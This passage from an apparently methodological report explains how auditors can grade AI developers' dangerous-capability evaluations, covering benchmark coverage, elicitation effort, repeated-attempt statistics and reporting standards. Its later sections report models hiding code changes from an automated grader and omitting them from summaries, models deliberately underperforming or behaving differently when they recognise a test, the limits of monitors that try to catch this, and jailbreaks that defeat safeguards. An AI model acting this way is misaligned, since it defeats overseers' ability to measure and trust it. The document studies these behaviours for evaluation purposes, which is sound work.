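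The coder found no questions on self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, or evading human oversight. It found 17 on CBRN weapons and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. Prandi and colleagues conclude that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous abilities as they emerge.

### What the zeros describe

That conclusion goes further than the corpus allows. MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks. BBQ tests for social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions from specialists. Nobody designed any of these to test whether a model can copy itself to another server.

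Prandi and colleagues' corpus lacked tests designed for dangerous capabilities. The SecureBio entry in their own table has ticks for both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they did not include its tests. They explain that they excluded benchmarks of pure technical performance, such as coding and mathematics, but that does not justify leaving out biosecurity. The omission matters because developers were publishing such results. Reed and colleagues compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found chemical or biological benchmarks in all three, including some version of the Virology Capabilities Test in each. An auditor who took the 17 CBRN questions as a measure of what developers had published would have badly underestimated it.

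Reed and colleagues looked only at chemistry and biology, so an auditor would have to read the cards of that period to find out what they contained on oversight, self-replication or AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also use specialised outside evaluators, but exclude this work because it is often confidential and not part of standardised public accountability. Some of it is public, however, including the METR and Apollo Research reports that Reuel and colleagues surveyed. The zeros are evidence about only six benchmarks, so they support the more modest claim, which Prandi and colleagues also make, that such benchmarks are not enough on their own to show compliance with the Code.

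The corpus appears to include training questions, so it may not accurately represent even those six. It contains 115,700 questions from MMLU, but the test on which models are scored has 14,042, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* page. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* page lists a separate auxiliary training set of 99,842 questions. Together these make 113,884, and MMLU's two small remaining sets could easily account for the other 1,816. The corpus also has 10,962 questions from CommonsenseQA, which is exactly the sum of the 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions that *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) lists for that dataset. If this reading is right, about 56% of the questions were training material and not part of any test that developers report.

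A different corpus can give a very different impression. The EuroSafeAI index in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) also uses the Code's four risks, but it starts from 19 safety benchmarks and has 1,188 items to place. Neither collection is a census of system cards. The unit of counting matters too. If every question is counted, MMLU outweighs TruthfulQA by more than 100 to one, and a human uplift study would add almost nothing to the total. A coverage matrix requires one record per test, so each of the three counts once.

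### How 642 questions became 88%

The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which of its four risks, so Prandi and colleagues built a crosswalk, a table that translates one set of categories into another. For each risk, they chose the capabilities and propensities that could plausibly contribute to it and added up the questions on them. The last column below counts only the questions on the most directly relevant capabilities.

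| Risk | Questions after the crosswalk | Share of corpus | Questions on the capability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy; 0 on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

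Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the corpus, tested manipulation directly. The category looks thoroughly covered because its total also includes 104,640 questions on hallucination and 56,249 on discriminatory bias. These arguably belong there, since a manipulator may use convincing falsehoods and play on stereotypes. But most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, as Prandi and colleagues themselves point out. Whether a model answers a chemistry question correctly doesn't show how persuasive it is.

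The 88.2% figure also counts labels as if they were questions, although one question can have several labels. The double counting makes little difference here, because counting only the most common relevant label within each benchmark still gives about 80% of the corpus. The percentage is misleading mainly because of what the crosswalk includes.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the row for loss of control. Of its 844 questions, 813 are labeled as misalignment with human intent. Prandi and colleagues report that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, which is no evidence that a model will accept being switched off.

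An auditor can avoid most of this by asking, for each test and threat, whether a different score would change anyone's estimate of the danger. If it wouldn't, the test doesn't belong in that row. If the link is debatable, the auditor should report direct and indirect evidence separately and publish the mapping of tests to threats, so that readers who disagree can recalculate the totals.

### Why a good kappa can hide a bad category

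A kappa of 0.75 describes the coder's performance across all 13 capabilities together, so it doesn't show how well the coder recognises any one of them, and it is least informative about the rare ones. If the coder's own counts are correct, a sample of 597 questions drawn in the same way would contain, on average, about 0.05 questions on CBRN weapons and 0.1 on cyberattacks. The sample most likely had none of either, in which case the coder could have missed every such question in the corpus without lowering its kappa.

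Suppose the five experts found no question on self-replication in their sample. The true share could still be as high as roughly 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is nearly 1,000 questions in the whole corpus. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even with a significant margin of error. That is probably true because of the kind of questions these benchmarks contain, but the validation adds almost no support for it.

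The coder seems to have mislabelled questions in some categories. It labelled 9,502 questions as testing whether a model can process several media, such as text and images. These were 81% of all its capability labels, but Prandi and colleagues concede that the vast majority of the questions involve no images or sound. It also labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as testing hallucination. The identical counts in two unrelated categories look like a coding error, though Prandi and colleagues credit the benchmark with being the only one to test harmful use in a meaningful way. The suspect labels make up more than half of the CBRN total in the crosswalk.

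About 120 of the 597 questions had two expert coders, but Prandi and colleagues don't report a kappa between them, so a reader can't tell whether 0.75 is close to the best that people achieve on this task.

An audit of system cards may involve a few hundred records, so people can do all the coding, and a language model is more useful for finding passages they overlooked. If a model does the coding, the auditor should test it separately on each rare category by planting known examples. For instance, the auditor could mix 50 questions from real biosecurity tests into the corpus and count how many the model recognises. If it labels only 20 correctly, it misses 60% of such questions, and a zero in that category is very weak evidence that the reports contain none.

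## Recording how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers did too little to bring it out. An auditor therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried before treating a low score as reassuring.

A case from 2024 shows how much the testers' effort can matter. Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2 tests, among other things, whether models can find and exploit memory errors in small programs. On its buffer overflow tasks, where the model must feed a program more data than its memory has room for, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

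Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought the set-up was unrealistically hard. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only the input that would break it, so it couldn't reason in writing, run the program or correct a near miss. They let the same model reason in writing and gave it a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, with up to 16 steps per attempt. They also reran Meta's version to see what repetition alone would achieve.

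| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning and tools | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Repeated attempts alone produced only partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from repetition to level off at around 0.50. Tools and reasoning helped much more, but not for every model. With 20 attempts, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo rose only from 0.19 to 0.21. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26 with tools, then 0.72 after the testers added one sentence to the prompt telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. An auditor therefore can't correct for a weak test by adding a standard amount to the score.

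Glazunov and Brand still thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could help professional security researchers much. Meta may have been right that 2024's models were not dangerous, but its test was poor evidence for that claim.

### Four levels of effort

The levels below have an E in front of them so that nobody confuses them with the evidence grades.

| Level | What the testers did | What the developer must state |
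|---|---|---|
| E1: default prompting | Gave the model each task in its standard form, without tools | The exact model version and the number of attempts |
| E2: tuned prompts and repeated attempts | Improved the prompts after studying failures, and let the model try each task several times | How they developed the prompts, and how the attempts make up the score |
| E3: tools and an agent framework | Gave the model tools, and software that lets it work through many steps | Which tools, whether the model had internet access, and the limits on steps or time |
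| E4: expert effort on a helpful-only version | Had specialists work on improving the performance of a version trained to help without refusing | How that version differs from the released one, who the specialists were, how long they worked, and any extra training on the task |

A test gets a level if the developer has stated the details in that row and in every row above it. The number of attempts goes beside the level ("E3, one attempt"), because testers may use excellent tools but try only once. If the developer states none of these details, the entry is "not reported" rather than E1, since the testers may have worked hard without describing it. The invented record in the previous section gets no level because it doesn't name the security tools or give the number of attempts.

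Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives more detail for some tests than for others. For the cyber tests, Anthropic lists Bash, Python, a code editor, a terminal tool and standard penetration-testing software. This is nearly enough for E3, but Anthropic gives the number of attempts only as "between pass@5 and pass@30". (Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds.) For the AI research tests, Anthropic says it refined the prompts by analysing failures, but its summary describes the tools only as "various tools". Each of these tests can be rated no higher than E2 unless its individual description adds more.

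The record should also include the date of the test, because elicitation that is good one year may be mediocre the next. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the best agent frameworks built by outsiders with a minimal one on a software engineering benchmark. The best frameworks reliably outperformed the minimal one, and in late 2024 they raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, though this may be because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

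### What repeated attempts can and can't show

If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, it fails *k* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Its chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.1 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With Anthropic's range of five to 30 attempts, the same model would solve the task 41% of the time with five attempts and 96% with 30. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts therefore can't tell from the score whether the model is weak or fairly strong.

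Testers also repeat runs to reduce noise rather than to give the model more chances to succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 difficult software tasks over 20 attempts, or 23%. This is a careful estimate of what the model achieves in one attempt. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 attempts may have been much higher. Results also depend on how testers score a long run. In another of Anthropic's tests, the model made a program more than seven times faster, then broke it and finished with a slower program than the original. Anthropic plotted the maximum speed-up in each run, but a tester who looked only at the final version would have recorded a failure.

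People disagree about whether to judge a model's danger by its success on a single attempt or over several. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models one attempt at AI research tasks, when real users can often try several times and keep the best result. Anthropic had earlier planned to count one success in ten as a pass, reasoning that a model which succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman mentions that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees.

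Whether the score for one attempt or for several is more relevant probably depends on the threat. Extra attempts help most when the user can recognise a success, as when a program visibly crashes. A novice following a faulty laboratory protocol might lose weeks before noticing, and an intruder whose first attempt sets off an alarm may not get a second. The auditor should record both scores where they exist and say which fits the threat.

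A model can also fail every run in a test and still have a substantial chance of succeeding with more tries. If it never succeeds in *n* independent runs, the highest true success rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 50 runs, *p* is about 5.8%. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials on eight of 11 challenges testing situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about the setting in which the model is running. For each of the eight, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, and a model with that rate would succeed at least once in 20 tries about 70% of the time. Getting the upper limit below 1% would take 299 runs without a success.

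Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that *p* stays the same, which is often false. Suppose a model solves 10% of 100 tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each task should solve about 65 of them. If it always solves the same ten and can't do the rest, ten attempts at each task solve only those ten. Applying the formula to the average, which is 10% in both cases, can therefore badly overstate what repetition would achieve.

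In Glazunov and Brand's tests on a corrected version of Meta's harder memory tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.26 on one attempt, using Meta's prompt and a better crash detector. The formula would predict 0.95 after ten attempts, but the actual score was 0.32, and another ten attempts added nothing. The model was presumably solving the same easy tasks each time. Success counts for each task would show whether it was, and a developer could publish them without revealing any dangerous content.

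Repeated failures have the same weakness. If a tool is broken or the software rejects the model's answer format, all 50 runs may fail for one reason and give hardly more information than a single run, so it helps if testers read some of the transcripts. Google checked the best, median and lowest-scoring runs on one of its tests and found no errors that it thought would invalidate the results.

### When a second test gives a different score

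Stein-Perlman claims more broadly that companies report results substantially, and sometimes massively, below what their models can do. Meta's benchmark is the best evidence for this. Stein-Perlman adds that Meta acknowledged the lack of reasoning and tools as a limitation in the benchmark's next version but used the same method again. Other well-known changes in score are harder to interpret.

Two of them involve RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from METR. A score of 0 matches the model's starting solution, and 1 matches an expert's. In early 2025 Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, METR had already got 0.51 on those tasks from the older Claude Sonnet 3.6, for which Anthropic's own figure was 0.21. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 is ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores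 for the two models. However, Anthropic had modified the tasks, and warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects poor elicitation, but admits to not having investigated how METR calculates its scores. The gap is a good reason to distrust 0.24 as an upper limit, but nobody has shown how much of it comes from the testers' effort.

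Stein-Perlman reports that Google DeepMind revised its own RE-Bench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting multiple attempts. The model card as updated in May 2025 lists 0.73, and Google explains only that it recalculated the result using METR's methodology. The accompanying text still puts the model's average at roughly 10–30% of expert performance and cites "poor median performance" as a reason to think the model couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Both figures could be correct if 0.73 reflects the best of several attempts and the lower range a typical one, but each alone gives a very different impression of the model.

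Google's 0.73 is also not comparable with Anthropic's 0.24, because Google left out two tasks that need internet access, and one of these appears to be among Anthropic's four.

The virology scores of o1 and o3 in the previous section both fell on the second test, which had a harder answer format. The testers hadn't drawn out more ability, so the auditor shouldn't record the change as a higher elicitation level. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format, on which the two models tied, may have reached its ceiling. They also note that SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report, and that the question sets differed slightly.

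Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked and concedes that the public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. A commenter on the post argued that under-elicitation is a smaller problem than it looks, because current tests don't require the long-term memory and continuous learning that real work demands. That is a good reason not to read too much into a high score, but it doesn't make a low score reliable when testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities.

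### What cards disclose

Reed and colleagues found that none of the three spring 2025 system cards they studied gave full details of elicitation for any chemical or biological benchmark, although these cards were among the most detailed of their time. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published later that year, includes the heading "Environment and elicitation" in its AI research tests. The text under it is less than a page long, but the separate heading makes the information easier for an auditor to find.

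The 2026 documents also contain some useful details, such as the tools Anthropic's red teamers had when they tested Mythos 5.1. A company that describes elicitation well for one test may not do so for the others, so the auditor has to check each test separately.

A second team's attempt is a valuable check on the first. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments METR carried out in partnership with developers, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, but it depends on the developers for access. An outside test also isn't necessarily stronger. UK AISI repeated each task ten times for each model in most of its evaluations, and still acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

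### Tests of what a model tends to do

The four levels are for tests of capability, where more effort gives a better estimate of the maximum. In a test of propensity, more pressure can change the behaviour being measured. For example, Anthropic collected records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from an automated grader. Anthropic then asked the model to summarise the work, without asking directly about the changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, mentioned them 96.2% of the time. Asking directly would probably have produced more confessions, but it would have tested how the model answers an accusation.

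For such a test, the elicitation field should record what the model had to do, what it knew, and whether anybody pushed it towards bad behaviour. The formula for repeated attempts still applies, with uses of the model in place of attempts. If the rate of omission is 3.8%, the chance of at least one omission in 100 independent sessions of this kind is about 98%.

### Safeguards off and safeguards on

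Whether safeguards were on or off gets its own field because it changes what a test measures. Testing with safeguards off shows what help the model could give someone who got past them, while testing with them on shows how much of that help a user actually gets.

A low score with safeguards on is weak evidence about capability, because the model may have refused the task rather than been unable to do it. An attacker may get past such refusals by finding a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards), retraining the model or stealing an unprotected copy. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested.

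*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. It found that most developers reported only one kind or neither. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refuse, but none with safeguards, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 included only results with safeguards. Practice has since changed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran its cyber tests on both the production and the helpful-only version.

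To show why both matter, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon.

| Model | Correct answers to mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
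| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally worrying if we consider only their knowledge. If we consider only compliance, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief who removed o1's safeguards would have a considerably more knowledgeable model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues present this as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. They had no access to versions without safeguards, and the mild questions are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

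Even a low compliance rate needs a record of how hard the testers tried. If a model complied with a request 15% of the time, independently on each rewording, ten rewordings would get at least one answer about 80% of the time. Rewording would make no difference if the model only ever answered the same 15% of requests. Level E4 doesn't apply to tests with safeguards on, because the helpful-only version has none. The equivalent for those tests is how long specialists spent trying to break the safeguards, which is sometimes the main result. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one as the other for certain kinds of malicious request.

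An auditor should enter results with safeguards off and results with safeguards on as separate records, even when both come from the same test and the same page.

### Models that recognise a test or fail on purpose

Everything so far assumes that the model is trying. If it recognises a test and behaves differently, the result may not describe its behaviour in real use. In propensity tests, this possibility mainly weakens good results, since the model may behave well only when it thinks it is being watched. In capability tests, it weakens low scores, since the model may have failed on purpose. High scores are safer to rely on, because a model can't fake a solution if the grading is sound.

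Deliberate failure is the clearest violation of independence between attempts, because the same motive can make the model fail every time. More attempts don't help, since even fifty failures by a model that is holding back put no upper limit on its true success rate.

UK AISI confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can subtly underperform when prompted to. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for models doing so unprompted. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about an intention to underperform, but in a few cases models recognized that they were being evaluated and acted differently.

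If the monitor caught every case and the transcripts were independent, the rule for zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.11% at 95% confidence. If the monitor caught only half the cases, the limit would be 0.22%. But a model might underperform without writing anything about it, as UK AISI acknowledges, and this search sets no limit on the rate of cases the monitor can't see.

Deliberate failure is also harder to detect on difficult tasks, and many tests of dangerous capabilities are difficult. In UK AISI's experiments with small models, probes that read the model's internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read its output became less accurate on harder tasks. Both lost accuracy with a larger model on a complex task involving tools. One possible reason is that monitors have difficulty telling deliberate failure from genuine mistakes, which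 are more common on difficult tasks.

The auditor can record whether the testers checked if the model was trying, what method they used and how many transcripts they examined, but can't determine whether it was trying. "Test recognition: not reported" is a useful entry beside a low score. That entry shouldn't lower the elicitation level, which describes only what the testers did.

### Why developers stop short of the highest level

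Some of developers' reasons for limiting elicitation are good. The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching the effort to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve. A test of what novices can do with a model doesn't need months of work by specialists. But the Forum also warns that even attackers with few resources can use jailbreaks or simple retraining to reach abilities that safety training hides. A refusal by the released model at level E1 is therefore too weak as evidence for any of the misuse rows. Matching effort to attackers suits the loss-of-control row even less, because there the danger comes from the model itself. A better standard for that row would be the best tools that the developer's own staff give the model.

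Another reason is that a model may be far below the level of concern. The Forum thinks developers can sometimes use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation, if the new model is only a small improvement. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it skipped its hardest cyber tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the model hadn't done well on the medium ones. This saves time when the period before a release is very short. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the elicitation behind the earlier result, and Anthropic's medium tasks are the ones with five to 30 attempts.

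Security precautions can also limit a test. Google doesn't allow internet access in these evaluations, so it dropped five of 81 challenges from a hacking test, in addition to the two RE-Bench tasks. Keeping a possibly dangerous agent off the internet is sensible, but real attackers have no such restriction. These results therefore add no evidence to the column for agents with network access.

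## Grading how much the evidence in a cell supports

Once a test has a record and an elicitation level, the auditor can grade it from 0 to 3. Reuel and colleagues devised this scale to score what developers and outsiders publish about social impacts.

| Grade | What the auditor found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation, or only general remarks about the danger |
| 1 | A mention without a result, such as "we test for this" |
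| 2 | A result, with too little about the method |
| 3 | A result with enough detail for a reader to interpret it |

A developer that admits it ran no test also gets a 0, though Reuel and colleagues, who set this rule, found no such admission. If a card gives a score and cites a paper for the method, the two documents count together, since the matrix records what the public can find.

The passages below, from three invented system cards, all concern attacks on company networks.

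- Card A: "We assessed the model's ability to attack networks and found no significant risk."
- Card B: "The model completed 31% of our network attack tasks. This is below our threshold of 50%, so it cannot carry out an attack alone."
- Card C: "We tested a helpful-only version of the final model on 40 simulated company networks, with a terminal, standard scanning tools and ten attempts per network. It took control of six networks at least once (15%, 95% confidence interval 7–29%). A security professional with eight hours per network took control of 22. Nobody was watching the networks for intruders. We conclude that the model cannot attack a company without expert help."

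Card A gets a 1 because it states a conclusion but no result. Card B gets a 2 because readers can't interpret its 31% without knowing how many tasks there were, how hard they were, what tools the model had, and how many attempts it got. Card C gets a 3.

### Three questions about each test

The auditor checks whether each test has a result, whether the developer reported it well enough to interpret, and whether it supports the developer's conclusion. The grade covers the first two. Support needs a separate entry because a well-reported result may not support the conclusion.

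In Card C, for example, the model took control of six networks without expert help, which counts against the conclusion. A real company with staff watching for intruders might be harder to attack, so the conclusion could still be true, but the test doesn't show that it is. The same result would support the weaker claim that the model did worse than a professional.

This field needs only four possible entries: "supports", "leaves open", "contradicts" and "can't tell", each with a one-line reason. Card C's result leaves its conclusion open. The auditor can't tell for card B, because its 50% threshold might be well chosen or arbitrary. When a developer offers a low score as a rule-out result, the auditor should also go through Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions about threat models, proxy tasks and elicitation.

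Reuel and colleagues examined only how tests were reported, not whether they were sound, because, they argued, nobody can assess a test's quality without adequate information about it. An auditor therefore has to settle the grade before judging the quality of the test.

### What counts as enough detail

Scores of 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart, because coders can interpret "enough detail" differently. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) defines it much more exactly for one kind of evidence, benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It lists 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

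| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who the attacker is; which scores would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who wrote the answer key; how far the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and limits |
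| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; margin of error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human experts' qualifications, scores and working conditions, or the reason for having no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For example, a developer that reports a margin of error gets half a point, or a full point if it also reports the number of runs. Some criteria are alternatives, so no single test has to meet all 28. A test with human graders, for instance, doesn't need a description of an automated grader.

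McCaslin and colleagues also wrote an example answer for each criterion. In one, for an invented test of laboratory troubleshooting, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks the skill, because science undergraduates reach 60% and multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A score above 60% is only slight evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for more testing. In another, before testing, a developer names five possible findings, such as novices doing at least 30 percentage points better with the model, and tells two government institutes that any three would raise the risk level.

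Under STREAM, developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if an independent body has seen them and confirms this in the report. Otherwise, STREAM credits only what is in the model report itself, so experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper don't count. This makes sense for a standard that tells developers how to write a report, but an auditor of public evidence should look up the paper and count the scores.

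McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. As a condition for a 3, this would be too strict to be useful, since nearly every cell would be stuck at 2. A workable rule takes one essential item from each of the first five groups:

- what the test measures, and for which threat
- the number of tasks and the form of the answers
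- the model version, the safeguard state and enough about elicitation to assign a level
- the score, with a margin of error or the number of runs
- something to compare the score with, such as experts or an earlier model

If any of these is missing, the grade is 2. The interpretation group has no item on the list because it concerns the developer's conclusion, which the auditor judges separately. The rule also works for cyber and other tests, though for propensity tests the test conditions listed in the previous section replace the elicitation level.

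### Three system cards under STREAM

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the spring 2025 cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 23 criteria, which appear to be the original 28 with the alternatives merged. For 16 of the 23, at least one benchmark in at least one card met the criterion in part, and for eight of those at least one met it in full. No card met any of the other seven, which included providing sample questions, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

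The figure of 16 reflects the best practice across all three cards, and the reporting on individual tests was much worse. The o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly for one biology benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The best-reported benchmark in the Claude card met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. The companies also left out different information. Only Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it omitted the human experts' scores that the other two included.

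The Gemini card compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did. Even so, readers will draw very different conclusions if they see that a model is roughly as good as experts than if they see only that it beats its predecessor.

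Some of the gaps have understandable causes. A published sample question might help an attacker or end up in training data, though Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier published one with the sensitive parts blacked out. Anthropic came closest to stating what would have changed its conclusion. It published a threshold for each test but did not explain how it would combine the results to assign a higher risk level.

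Other reviewers used a more lenient standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven companies, credits Anthropic's chemical and biological section for Claude 4 with a "high level of detail". The two assessments are compatible because the institute compared companies with each other, and some had published nothing on the subject. It also counted red teaming and an uplift trial, which are outside STREAM's scope. An auditor who quotes either assessment should say what the card was measured against.

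Three cards from spring 2025 are also a poor guide to practice in late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the exercise on newer models.

### Who ran the test, and with what access

STREAM includes little about the people behind a test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked at this side of reporting. They used nine components to score 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and 2025. Each component got 2 for comprehensive reporting, 1 for minimal reporting and 0 for none.

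| Component | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 |
| All nine | 0.86 |

"Access and resources" covers how much of the system the evaluators could see, whether safeguards were on, and how much time and computing power they had. Seven of the 20 reports included some of this information, but none was comprehensive. "Integrity" covers how the evaluators were chosen, who paid them and any conflicts of interest. Only three reports mentioned any of this, mostly about the people who took part in human baselines. None of the 20 reports stated what change to the model would make the results out of date.

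The access score is the most worrying one for a coverage matrix. An outside evaluator who had a few days with a filtered model may report a low result that means very little, and a reader who doesn't know about the limited access can't discount it. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SecureBio states that it had two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the API's biological content filter switched off. Two sentences are enough to fill in the record's fields for model version and safeguard state. SecureBio now follows published principles on independence and transparency, which expand on the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard.

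Low integrity scores don't lower the evidence grade, because a reader can interpret a result without knowing who paid for it, but they do affect how much to trust the result. The auditor should record the evaluator's funding and access, or enter "not reported".

### Missing settings and conflicting scores

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in less depth. It combines public databases of evaluation results, benchmark descriptions and model details, and flags what is missing. On 4 June 2026 it held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

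Anyone rerunning a test needs to know at least the temperature and the maximum length of the model's answers, and for agent tests also the plan and limits of the evaluation. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these details. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported on the same model and benchmark, outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, compared with 0.0% for developers' entries.

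If a grade of 3 required that anybody could rerun the test, almost no test would earn it. A reader can usually interpret a score without knowing the sampling temperature. The limit on answer length matters more, because an answer that is cut off may be marked wrong, which makes the model look weaker than it is. If either setting is missing, a reasonable compromise is to record it as "not reported" and lower the grade only if the gap could change the conclusion.

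The database can also make reporting look worse than it is. A setting may be missing from an entry but present in the original paper, so the auditor should check the source before lowering a grade. The database can also understate how well the benchmarks themselves are documented. The median benchmark has 10.7% of the recommended information, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a matching description in the database. The other two-thirds, including the median benchmark, start with most fields blank. Among the benchmarks for GPT-5, those with a matching description averaged 93% and the rest averaged 11%.

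Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% have results from only one party. Developer-only results are more common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

When several organisations score the same model on the same metric, their scores often disagree. *Evaluation Cards* reports 181 groups of such scores, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differ by more than 5%. The share falls to 7.2% when counted over all pairs with more than one reporting party, presumably because many of those pairs have no metric in common to compare.

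Some of the differences are large. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics test MATH-500 range from 84.7% to 98.9%. Llama 3.2 has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, though the gap could come from mixing up the different model sizes that share that name. Small differences may be due to chance. If two organisations each draw 200 questions at random from the same large collection, and the model can answer half of that collection, their scores will differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, which the threshold does not account for.

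A single well-reported result can earn a 3 even if another tester would get a very different result. The auditor should note whether anyone else has run the test, but should not change the grade on that basis.

### Well-reported tests can be bad tests

All these scales measure reporting. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives outside reviewers the information they need to discover the flaws. Staufer and colleagues would give a report full marks for review if it admitted that nobody reviewed the test and justified the omission. *Evaluation Cards* warns about "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test.

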